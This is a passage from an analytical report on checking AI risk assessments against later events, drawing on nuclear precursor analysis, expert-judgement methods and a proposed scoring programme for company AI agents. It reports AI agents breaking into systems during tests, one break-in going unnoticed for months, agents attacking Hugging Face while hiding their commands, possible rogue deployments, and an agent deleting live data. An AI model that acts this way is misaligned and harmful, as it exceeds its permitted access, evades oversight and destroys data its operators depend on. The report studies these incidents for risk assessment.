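It is too early to judge whether older forecasts of acceleration were right. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave median probabilities of 20.5% and 18% that progress would become three times as fast if AI first outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. METR's finding that AI mainly assists research gives no sign that this condition has been met.

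METR has since added its own prediction. It saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the following 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times and it wasn't confident.

### Forecasts of how long agents can work

Risk assessments often rely on limits to what agents can do. For example, Anthropic's pilot report relied partly on Opus 4 being unreliable at complex tasks longer than tens of minutes. METR measures such limits with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need.

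By December 2025, the limit on task length depended heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%, so an assessor could still have described Claude Opus 4.5 as unreliable beyond tens of minutes. By May 2026, the longest 80% horizon had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, and that description no longer fitted the best models.

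In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The median answer was 3.4 hours, only about 10% above the value METR measured in May, even though that value had risen nearly sevenfold in the previous five months. METR's revision of its task set in January may account for a small part of that rise.

The May value is still the latest dependable one, because METR (June 2026) didn't consider its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. The forecast remains open until 31 December, but it will probably prove too low, since one slightly better model would exceed it. Any single reading is noisy because there are few long tasks, as The Decoder notes of the December results, so a reading just above 3.4 hours would not by itself show that the panel was badly wrong.

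For a company assessing an agent, the speed of the change matters more than the panel's exact error. A safety argument that depends on an agent failing at three-hour tasks needs a set date for rechecking that premise.

### What companies told their investors

The largest comparison of warnings with later incidents is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). US securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The paper compares these disclosures with AI incidents to see which kinds of harm the companies had mentioned beforehand.

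They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after. They sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk and counted a match if the company had disclosed the incident's type:

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
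| Disclosed in the next filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) | 944 |
| Not disclosed in the next filing | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) | 957 |
| Total | 852 (44.8%) | 1,049 (55.2%) | 1,901 |

Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 44.8% of cases, and in half of all cases they disclosed it neither before nor after. Google had disclosed the type of risk involved when its chatbot Gemini told a student to die in November 2024. It had not done so for a change to its search algorithms that month, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to public information.

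Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5, did most of the coding. Across 100 incidents, Opus agreed closely with a human coder (kappa = 0.92). The two models also agreed well with each other, but this is a less convincing check because they come from the same developer.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested the matching rule in two ways. They sampled 94 of the incidents with disclosures both before and after, and two independent coders confirmed in 89 of them that the filing described the harm that occurred. This check can find false matches but not warnings the models missed. The researchers also broadened the categories. With 7 categories instead of 24, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 50% to 42%. When a mention of any AI harm counted as a match, it fell to 26%.

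The matching is still lenient. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which would count as a partial match at best in a strict back-test. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports also rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Companies can raise their coverage by disclosing more, without analysing anything. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a precedent from cybersecurity, where risk disclosures became less closely associated with later breaches after the regulator's 2011 guidance led companies to disclose such risks regardless of their exposure.

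The study is indirect evidence about AI agents because it covers every kind of AI, from facial recognition to driver assistance, and its documents are warnings to investors rather than hazard analyses. A company may know that its product could harm the public and leave this out because the harm would cost the company nothing, so the missing 50% isn't an estimate of what safety engineers overlook. The 67% for system failures applies best to agents because companies have a financial reason to mention those failures, though a third of these incidents still belonged to a type that the company hadn't disclosed.

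### Expert predictions for 2030

A much larger group of experts has made predictions that nobody can score yet. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI over the five years to late 2030. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers.

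The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments add no further safeguards. Their estimate was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for reckless competition between developers. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, they still put five risks above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

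Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The confidence interval shows how uncertain the panel's average is, but not how far that average may lie from the truth.

The panel gave eighteen risks at least a 10% chance each of becoming catastrophic by late 2030, so the expected number that do is at least 1.8, regardless of how the risks are related. If the risks were independent, the chance that none would become catastrophic would be at most 0.9^18, or 15%. But the categories overlap heavily. If the same few events would cause most of the catastrophes, the chance of seeing none could be as high as 78.5%, which is 100% minus the 21.5% forecast for dangerous capabilities. Seeing no catastrophes by late 2030 would therefore count strongly against the panel if the risks were independent, but hardly at all if they overlapped that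 much.

Events so far don't show whether the forecast is correct. A 21.5% chance of a catastrophe over five years, spread evenly, is about 4.7% a year, so a correct forecast would still give about a 95% chance of no catastrophe in the first year.

Anyone scoring the study in 2030 will also have to settle several definitions, preferably well before the results are in. Each estimate assumes one of two scenarios, but the world may end up with some safeguards and not others. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI-assisted biological weapon would plausibly count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, so one attack could make two forecasts come true. People could also dispute whether a threshold such as the collapse of global democracy has been met. The financial scale, as the study describes it, has a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones,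 which start above $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The data are public, so other researchers can propose rules now.

The verdicts below describe the position in early November 2026.

| Prediction | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 and February 2026: very low risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 | No known catastrophe; four break-ins during tests, three of them by later models | Untouched |
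| Anthropic, October 2025: many people can see what the model is doing | One break-in stayed unnoticed for about seven months | Weakened for tests that outside suppliers host |
| METR, May 2026: internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments | Newer OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | Supported, if the attack fits the definition |
| METR, May 2026: rogue deployments will become more robust within months | The agents hid their commands, but Hugging Face stopped them | Unresolved |
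| Anthropic, February 2026: very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Research sped up, mostly with later models | Untouched |
| METR, May 2026: AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it fully | Progress about twice as fast, mainly through assistance | Supported, on evidence that outsiders can't check |
| Greenblatt: a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR's estimate is about 2, possibly as low as 1.3 | Probably too low |
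| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026: an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year | 3 hours 6 minutes in May | Open until 31 December; probably too low |
| Companies' warnings to investors, compared with 1,901 incidents | 44.8% of a type disclosed beforehand, 50% never disclosed | Partial coverage, under a generous matching rule |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025: at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 risks | One of the five years has passed | Not yet possible to score |

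## What older safety fields found when they checked analyses against events

Nuclear engineers began calculating the risk of reactor accidents when they had hardly any accidents to learn from. They have since had about fifty years to compare their analyses with events.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The first large analysis of this kind was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400. It used fault trees, which NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed to calculate how likely a chain of malfunctions is. *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the study's troubles to its purpose, because some officials wanted to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. The team improved on earlier fault trees but had little data. The study's executive summary still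 presented very low accident probabilities with great confidence.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method, called some calculations "indefensible" and objected to the summary's "soothing tones". The NRC accepted these findings and disavowed the summary. Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

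The Three Mile Island accident restored the reputation of WASH-1400, because the study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. That was a success, since an analyst who considered only large pipe breaks would have missed both. Under the strict matching rule for a back-test, though, it would count as a partial match, because "operator error" covers many accidents and the study had examined only two reactors in detail, neither of them of Three Mile Island's design.

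The study's numbers are harder to judge. It had estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The accident came after only about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt that early was 2%. Yet a Los Alamos evaluation, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, found the accident consistent with the study. That evaluation used the study's estimate for a release of radioactivity as small as the one that occurred, rather than its estimate for a core melt.

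Consistency with the accident record would be weak evidence for a study in any case. One accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible with any rate between about one in 70 and one in 16,000 reactor-years (a 95% confidence interval), so a study that was wrong by a factor of a hundred could have passed the same test.

### Calculating how close a near miss came

In 1978, the Lewis committee had also recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors, events that could have been part of a chain leading to a severe accident. An important one had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve there opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. A valve with the same function stuck open during the Three Mile Island accident eighteen months later. Analysing precursors might have helped to prevent that accident, but the NRC started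 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme just after it, in the summer of 1979.

The programme estimates how close each precursor came to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and begins to melt. The analyst takes the things that went wrong as given and calculates how likely the rest of the chain was. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the grid. The reactor shuts down, but the fuel still needs cooling and the pumps need electricity. Emergency generator A fails to start, while generator B works normally. If a generator fails one time in 50, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in one case out of ten, the conditional probability of core damage is:

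1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500

The analyst gives the storm and the failure of generator A a probability of 1 each, because both have already happened. Generator B worked, but the analyst still uses its usual failure rate of one in 50, because it could have failed. The analyst also has to ask why A failed. If contaminated fuel stopped it and B uses the same tank, one in 50 is far too low.

A fault can be a precursor even if nothing puts it to the test. Suppose generator A is broken for three months before anyone notices, and no storm comes. If the plant loses its grid connection 0.03 times a year, the probability of core damage by this route during those months was:

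0.25 × 0.03 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.000015

If generator A had been working, the figure would have been one-fiftieth as large, so the fault accounted for nearly all of it. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a fault is a precursor if it adds at least one in a million to the probability of core damage, and a significant precursor if it adds at least one in a thousand.

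Some real events came much closer to core damage than that. In 1975, an engineer at the Browns Ferry plant used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling systems. The NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage for that event at 0.4. At Rancho Seco in 1978, faulty instruments showed that a steam generator still held enough water, so the operators let it boil dry. The NRC puts the conditional probability for that event at 0.3.

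The stuck valve at Davis-Besse is rated 0.001, meaning one chance in a thousand of ending badly, which is the lowest value that counts as significant. More than twenty other events from before Three Mile Island are rated higher. A regulator with this list in early 1979 who started at the top would probably have reached the valve too late. The rating may still be right, since events that unlikely sometimes happen.

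However, ranking events by how close they came to disaster can hide a recurring fault. Relief valves of this type stuck open again at Crystal River in 1980, Davis-Besse in 1985 and Turkey Point in 1986. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recommends ranking types of precursor by how often they occur as well as by how dangerous each event was. He regrets that the urgency after Three Mile Island led the programme to concentrate on danger.

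### From near misses to an accident rate

Analysts can also combine precursors into an estimate of how often core damage should occur. They add up the conditional probabilities and divide by the operating time:

accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years

If three precursors occur in 100 reactor-years, and their probabilities of leading to an accident were 0.01, 0.002 and 0.0005, the estimated accident rate is the sum of those probabilities divided by the reactor-years. That is 0.0125/100, or one accident in 8,000 reactor-years, although no accident has occurred.

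For the programme's first report, analysts screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. Sattison reports that these gave an accident rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year, or one accident in about 430 reactor-years. This rate was nearly fifty times the one in WASH-1400. The precursors from 1980 and 1981 gave a rate about one-fourteenth as high. The analysts used the same process for both periods, so much of the drop probably reflects safer plants. Sattison attributes it to more reliable systems, extra protective features and fewer failures that occurred together.

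A few judgements account for most of these totals. At the NRC's listed ratings, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco would together contribute 0.7 accidents over roughly 400 reactor-years, about three quarters of the first estimate. More recently, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) reports 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Halving the ratings of those two events would cut the total by about a third.

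The sum also leaves out events the analysts could not quantify. In 1990, they identified 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that were impractical to analyse or lacked sufficient information. Some of those 53 may have been harmless, but leaving them all out has the same effect as assigning each a risk of zero.

Events that don't fit a risk model are especially useful for validating it. An analyst rates a precursor by finding its place in the model's chains of failures. Sattison points out that if a noteworthy event has no place there, the model may be inadequate. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the non-negligible US precursors between 2000 and 2010. This is close to a coverage test of models that had been in development for a quarter of a century.

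Detailed models were not necessarily complete. The risk model of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland has 4,260 fault trees, 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation. Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom works at Leibstadt, stress that nobody can prove mathematically that such a model includes every sequence. They also complain that only highly specialised experts can attempt to understand models of this size, which makes it harder for an outside reviewer to notice what is missing.

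### Predicted and observed core damage

The world's nuclear reactors have accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years of operation, enough to compare predicted accident rates with actual accidents. International guidelines call for at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years at old plants and one per 100,000 at new ones. Wheatley and colleagues calculate that, at the stricter rate, the expected number of accidents over that period would have been 0.15, with an 86% chance of none.

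The actual number of core meltdowns was five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is an average of one in 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. On this count, the reactors operated so far have clearly been more dangerous than the guideline for new plants allows.

Whether the accident record contradicts the older guideline depends on how one counts accidents. An analyst could count five or only two. The lower count treats the three reactor failures at Fukushima as one accident, because a single tsunami caused them all, and leaves out Chernobyl, because Western plants don't share its design. If the true rate had been one in 10,000, the expected number would have been 1.5. The probability of five or more accidents would then have been about 2%, but the probability of two or more would have been 44%.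 A fair test would have needed a counting rule set before 2011.

The average is also weak evidence about today's reactors, because it includes plants from before the improvements that followed Three Mile Island. Wheatley and colleagues therefore used precursors to track the US rate over time and found that it fell by two orders of magnitude after the accident, to a level that supports current estimates below one in 10,000.

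This result calls for caution because precursor ratings come from the same kind of risk model as the estimates they are meant to check, so a sequence missing from the models could be missing from both. Sattison had also warned against deriving an overall trend from the programme's reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its selection criteria and models. Part of the hundredfold drop may come from changes in how analysts measured the risk. Wheatley and colleagues also caution that their method may not fully capture rare accidents beyond what a plant's designers planned for, such as Fukushima.

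The tsunami also struck the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. One of its four external power lines survived, and skilled operators prevented core damage. A count of accidents would omit this event, but a precursor analysis would show how much depended on that one line.

### Predicting what people will do

Operators caused part of the damage at Three Mile Island and prevented damage at Fukushima Daini, so a reactor's risk model needs estimates of human error. The International HRA (human reliability analysis) Empirical Study tested such estimates. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway had 14 crews of licensed operators handle simulated accidents, including a burst tube in a steam generator. Some versions had extra faults that made the instruments misleading. Before seeing any results, teams of analysts, most using different methods, predicted how often crews would fail at each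 task and why.

No method did best throughout. The teams' probabilities for the same task often differed widely, and analysts tended to do better when they had worked out in detail how the accident would look from the control room. Most methods were used by only one team, so a poor result could have come from either the method or the analysts. In a later study at a US plant's simulator, more than one team used the same method, and their estimates still varied considerably. The estimates therefore depended a good deal on who did the analysis, as they did among the teams at the ammonia plant.

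The number of crews limits what such an experiment can test. If all 14 succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% (a 95% upper bound). Simulator results can show whether analysts recognise which tasks are hard, but they can't distinguish an error rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand, which risk models often require.

This design is one of the easiest to copy for AI agents. Researchers can run an agent through the same simulated task thousands of times, using few resources compared with the time of 14 licensed crews. Analysts would write down their predictions first, as at Halden, and several of them would use each method. Comparing the predictions with the results would measure how well the analysts anticipate an agent's behaviour in the simulator, which may differ from its behaviour in live use.

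### Hospital analyses and incident reports

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs: are they valid?* (2012), by Shebl, Franklin and Barber, tested a simpler kind of analysis used in medicine. The researchers asked two teams of staff at a British hospital to analyse how the hospital used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team mapped the process, listed what could go wrong and scored each failure. The researchers then compared the results with direct observation, the opinions of other staff and the hospital's database of incident reports.

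Observation confirmed that the teams had mapped the steps of care accurately, but their lists of failures were less complete. Other staff named failures that the teams had missed, and neither team had listed omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure in the database. The teams' scores also did not match the reports on similar incidents.

The teams knew the process well but overlooked an ordinary failure that their own colleagues reported regularly. A quick check of the database would have corrected the lists, and Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience. The comparison of scores is weaker evidence, because staff report only some incidents and may notice an omitted dose more easily than a slightly wrong one. But incomplete reporting can't explain why the lists left out omitted doses.

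The booking company's engineers could make the same mistake by mapping every credential correctly but failing to list the agent's most frequent error. They should read the support tickets and shell logs before they finish their analysis.

### Whether the numbers need to be accurate

Even with these tests, there is little evidence that quantitative risk analysis is accurate, as Goerlandt and colleagues found, and most of the tests concern one industry. Defenders often reply that a risk analysis should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions, not by its accuracy.

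Nuclear power offers some support for this defence. According to the NRC historian, engineers could use the method to make reactors safer once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. By 1982, the agency's chairman considered it important for licensing reviews, new designs and decisions about what to inspect. Wheatley and colleagues likewise see the main value of these models in comparing options. A model that overstates every pipe's failure rate by a factor of ten may still identify the right pipe to replace.

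That argument works only if the errors affect all the options roughly equally. For example, a model that leaves out floods will rank a flood wall last. So the relative figures need testing too. The NRC's models missed 30% of precursors, which is a reason to doubt some of those figures.

The benefit of the decisions is also hard to measure without the disputed numbers. The owners of the Beznau plant in Switzerland spent half a billion dollars on bunkered safety systems, and the calculated risk of core damage fell sharply. The systems very probably made the plant safer, but the size of the improvement comes from a risk model, so it isn't independent evidence that such models are useful. Getting that evidence would require comparing plants that used the analysis with similar plants whose engineers relied on their own judgement to decide how to spend the same money. None of the studies here made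 that comparison.

People also keep using the absolute figures. Regulators compare them with limits, and governments need them to weigh nuclear power against other sources of energy. Wheatley and colleagues observe that decision-makers rely on the models for this because they lack a better source. The defence doesn't cover that use. An engineer may not need an accurate total to find the weakest part of a system with a fault tree, but an insurer needs one to set a premium.

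### What carries over to AI agents

The logic of fault trees and event trees applies to AI agents with little change. An analyst can draw the chain of events from a destructive command to the permanent loss of the booking company's records as easily as one that starts with a storm and a failed generator.

Precursor analysis also applies to AI agents. Suppose the agent deletes live data and the engineers restore it the next morning. Based on the assessor's figures for detection and response, the loss had about a 4% chance of becoming permanent. The company could also rate a fault that the agent never exploited. If the broad credential had stayed in place for half a year, during which the assessor expected 0.24 deletions of live data, it would have added about 0.01 expected permanent losses. That gives the company a reason to investigate even though no customer noticed anything.

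The probabilities in such a calculation are less reliable than those in a nuclear one. For its first report, the US programme calculated failure rates from eleven years of observed failures and estimates of how often each system had to work. The same approach would work for some parts of the agent's chain. Backup software, for example, fails in much the same way from month to month, and the company can count its restore drills. But a new model or a changed prompt can alter the agent's behaviour overnight. When Wang and colleagues replicated the Replit deletion, the danger depended heavily on the model. A company that replaces an agent's model therefore has to measure again, whereas someone who replaces a pump with another of the same type can usually keep the old failure rate.

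Nuclear analysts also had time to refine their models. They began with one generic set of event trees for each of the two US reactor types and later sorted the plants into classes. By 1994, they had 75 plant-specific models for a fleet of more than 100 reactors. Sattison explains that, at each stage, a model that was too specific had too little data behind it and one that was too generic gave limited insight. An insurer who pools agents from many firms must also choose how specific to be. A narrow group, such as coding agents that use the same model and have the same permissions, may exist for only a few months before the firms upgrade.

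A popular agent can perform more tasks in a week than a reactor's safety systems face in decades, so frequent errors soon become measurable. Rare, severe harms remain hard to measure. The nuclear industry accumulated only two to five accidents over 15,000 reactor-years, and most of its reactors kept the same basic design throughout.

The largest difference is in reporting. US law requires nuclear plants to report every failure of a safety function and every deviation from the terms of their licence. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at each plant, and the penalties for concealment are severe. Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". In 2024, the programme received 165 reports and screened out 141 of them. A voluntary catalogue would probably never have received most of those 141 reports, but having them allows the programme to say that the other 24 were the ones that mattered.

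Operators of AI agents mostly decide what to look for and what to disclose. Even a developer that discloses what it finds can overlook an incident for months, as Anthropic did with the break-in of January 2026. A precursor programme that depended on such reports could assess each reported near miss, but it could not combine them into an accident rate, because the number of unreported near misses would be unknown.

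## How to build a track record

A company can start checking its own assessments without waiting for reporting laws like those in nuclear power. Suppose a freight company runs 40 AI agents. Ten write code, 20 answer customers and issue refunds, and 10 pay invoices. Each agent handles about 10,000 tasks a year. The company could start the following programme in January 2027, and an auditor or regulator could run it across many companies.

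### The register and the scoring schedule

The company numbers its agents and opens a register with one entry for each, so nobody can later leave out the assessments that turned out badly. Each entry contains the assessment, the assessor's name, and the agent's model, tools and permissions on the date of the assessment. The company then calculates the entry's digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and sends the fingerprint to its insurer the same day. Assessors can add dated corrections, but the company keeps the original entry.

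Each entry also contains a few claims that someone will score. Five claims per agent make 200 in total:

| Claim about each agent | Example forecast | Scored after |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions | The access controls will block one action per 1,000 tasks | 3 months |
| Detection | 80% chance that staff notice a staged incident within 24 hours | 3 months |
| Recovery | 90% chance that a surprise recovery drill succeeds | 6 months |
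| Near miss | 10% chance that the agent does damage that staff manage to reverse | 12 months |
| Severe harm | 1% chance of a permanent loss above $100,000 | 12 months |

Assessors who want a good score will prefer easy claims, such as that an agent has a 99.9% chance of causing no disaster next week. The company can prevent this by setting the five claims itself. It can also let a reviewer design the staged incident to test a premise that the assessment's conclusion depends on. If an assessment relies on a payment limit, for example, the reviewer could submit a false invoice just below that limit.

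The company should also compare each assessor with a simple baseline. Suppose staff notice 32 of the 40 staged incidents. A baseline forecast of 80% for every agent gets an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. An assessor who can tell that staff watch ten agents poorly might forecast 35% for those and 95% for the rest. If those probabilities are right, the expected score is about 0.09. The difference between the scores measures what the assessor knows about individual agents. Easy claims add almost nothing to this difference because the baseline also scores well on them.

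After the assessors submit their work, the company picks eight of the 40 agents at random and has a second team analyse them independently. If the second team finds no important gap in any of the eight original assessments, as many as 11 of the 40 could still have one (a 95% upper bound). Someone also plants five flaws in each of four other assessments before the reviewers see them. The share of planted flaws that the reviewers miss gives a rough estimate of the share of real flaws they miss.

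Someone who wrote none of the assessments scores the claims on the three dates. Each time, the company publishes the number of claims due, the average scores, the number of claims it couldn't resolve, and a description of the worst misses. The company can't easily hide a miss, because the insurer knows from the register how many claims there were.

Once scores are published, people will try to raise them. Assessors may turn down agents that are hard to predict, and monitoring staff may learn to recognise staged incidents without getting better at noticing real ones. The company can reduce both problems by assigning agents to assessors at random and staging a different kind of incident each time.

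### What 40 agents can show in a year

For each agent, the company needs to log the number of tasks, how often the agent used each tool, which permissions it had and for how long, and which model and instructions it ran on. It also needs to record tests separately from live use, because a combined count would hide differences in how agents behave in the two settings. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup.

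The company can test a predicted rate more clearly when the events are frequent. If the assessors predict one blocked action per 1,000 tasks, the company should see about 100 in the first three months, and chance would rarely change that by more than 20. A count of 150 would show that the assessors had underestimated the rate, unless one malfunctioning agent caused a burst of blocked actions. But a single agent should produce only two or three in that time, so the company learns much less about the assessment of any one agent.

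The staged incidents are a rougher test of the forecasts. If the assessors forecast an 80% chance of detection for every agent, 27 to 37 detections out of 40 would be compatible with their forecasts, while 24 would be strong evidence against them. If they forecast a 10% chance of a near miss for every agent, one to eight near misses would be compatible. These ranges assume that the agents' results are independent. If one team monitors all 40 agents, a bad week could affect many results at once.

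The company will learn little about severe harm. Forecasts of 1% per agent imply 0.4 severe losses a year across the 40 agents. If the forecasts are right, there is a 67% chance of a year without a severe loss. If the true risk is 5% per agent, that chance is still 13%. After a year with no severe losses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 7% on the yearly risk per agent. The company therefore can't tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, rank its assessors on severe harm, or conclude that any particular agent is safe.

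Models also change faster than these records accumulate. If the company replaces every agent's model in July, it will have only 20 deployment-years with each version, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. The assessors' record remains useful because it measures how well they predict, though skill with one model may not carry over to the next. The company can test whether it does by asking them before each upgrade to predict how the number of blocked actions will change, then running the old and new models on the same tasks.

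### Cooke's classical model

Once several assessors have records, the company has to decide how much to trust each of them. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model. Experts answer the client's questions, whose answers nobody knows, along with calibration questions from the same field. The analyst already knows the answers to the calibration questions or will soon learn them. In a study of food-borne illness, for example, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

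The experts don't have to know the exact number. Instead, they usually give three percentiles. An expert's 5th percentile is a value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, and the 50th and 95th percentiles work the same way. If these percentiles are accurate, the true answers should fall into the four resulting intervals with these probabilities:

p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)

With N calibration questions, let sᵢ be the share of true answers that fall into interval i. The analyst calculates:

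r = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty interval contributes zero. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as r. This is a p-value, roughly the chance that an expert with accurate percentiles would do at least this badly through bad luck.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' percentiles and the true answer, plus a small margin. If bᵢ is the share of that range inside interval i, the expert's information score for the question is:

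I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ)

This version treats all values in the range as equally likely beforehand. Analysts use a logarithmic scale for quantities that vary by orders of magnitude. The analyst averages I over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by this average, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Software normally sets the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

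Suppose three assessors answer ten questions and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Assessor | True answers in each of the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 59% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0 |

Assessor C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten answers were outside them. Narrow ranges can't make up for this, because information scores within a panel typically differ by less than a factor of 3, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*).

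The difference between A and B may be luck. An expert with perfectly accurate percentiles is equally likely to get any calibration score from 0 to 1, so 0.68 isn't clearly better than 0.31. Cooke acknowledges that ten questions reveal only large differences, such as the one between C and the others.

Cooke prefers this score to adding up a Brier score for each question. If an expert forecasts a 50% chance of heads for each of 100 coin tosses, the total Brier score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The freight company should therefore also check its assessors' calibration, for example by comparing all their 80% forecasts with how often those events happened.

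### Evidence for the weights, and the dispute over it

The true answers to the questions a client cares about rarely become known, so researchers test the experts' weights by cross-validation. They calculate the weights from some of the calibration questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 professional studies with 7 to 17 calibration questions each. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 26 wins would be about one in a thousand.

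*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) updated the comparison with 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them. These wins were on calibration × information, the same product that the method uses to set the weights. Performance weights won because they gave much narrower ranges. Equal weights were better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, so a company that worries mainly about overconfidence could reasonably choose them.

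The same update compared the accuracy of single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for percentiles and combining their full distributions, which a company can do without calibration questions.

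In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen tested whether weighting experts by their performance on one set of questions improves predictions on other questions. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and used them to predict the omitted answer. According to Colson and Cooke, performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, which was not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng later found a significant advantage in 28 studies but not in a larger set of 40.

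Cooke objects that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose a coin lands heads and tails equally often, and one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. The experts deserve equal weight, but if the analyst leaves out one tail, the remaining tosses contain one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the missing tail a probability of 32% instead of 50%. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect, so the weighted forecast loses accuracy on every toss.

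That is a good reason to leave out several questions at once, but the result still depends on how many are left out. When Colson and Cooke used only 20% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in 19 of 33 studies, which could easily be chance. In one study, performance weights did worse however the questions were split. Cooke developed the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews, although the data are public. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, describes continuing disagreement about whether such weights are worthwhile.

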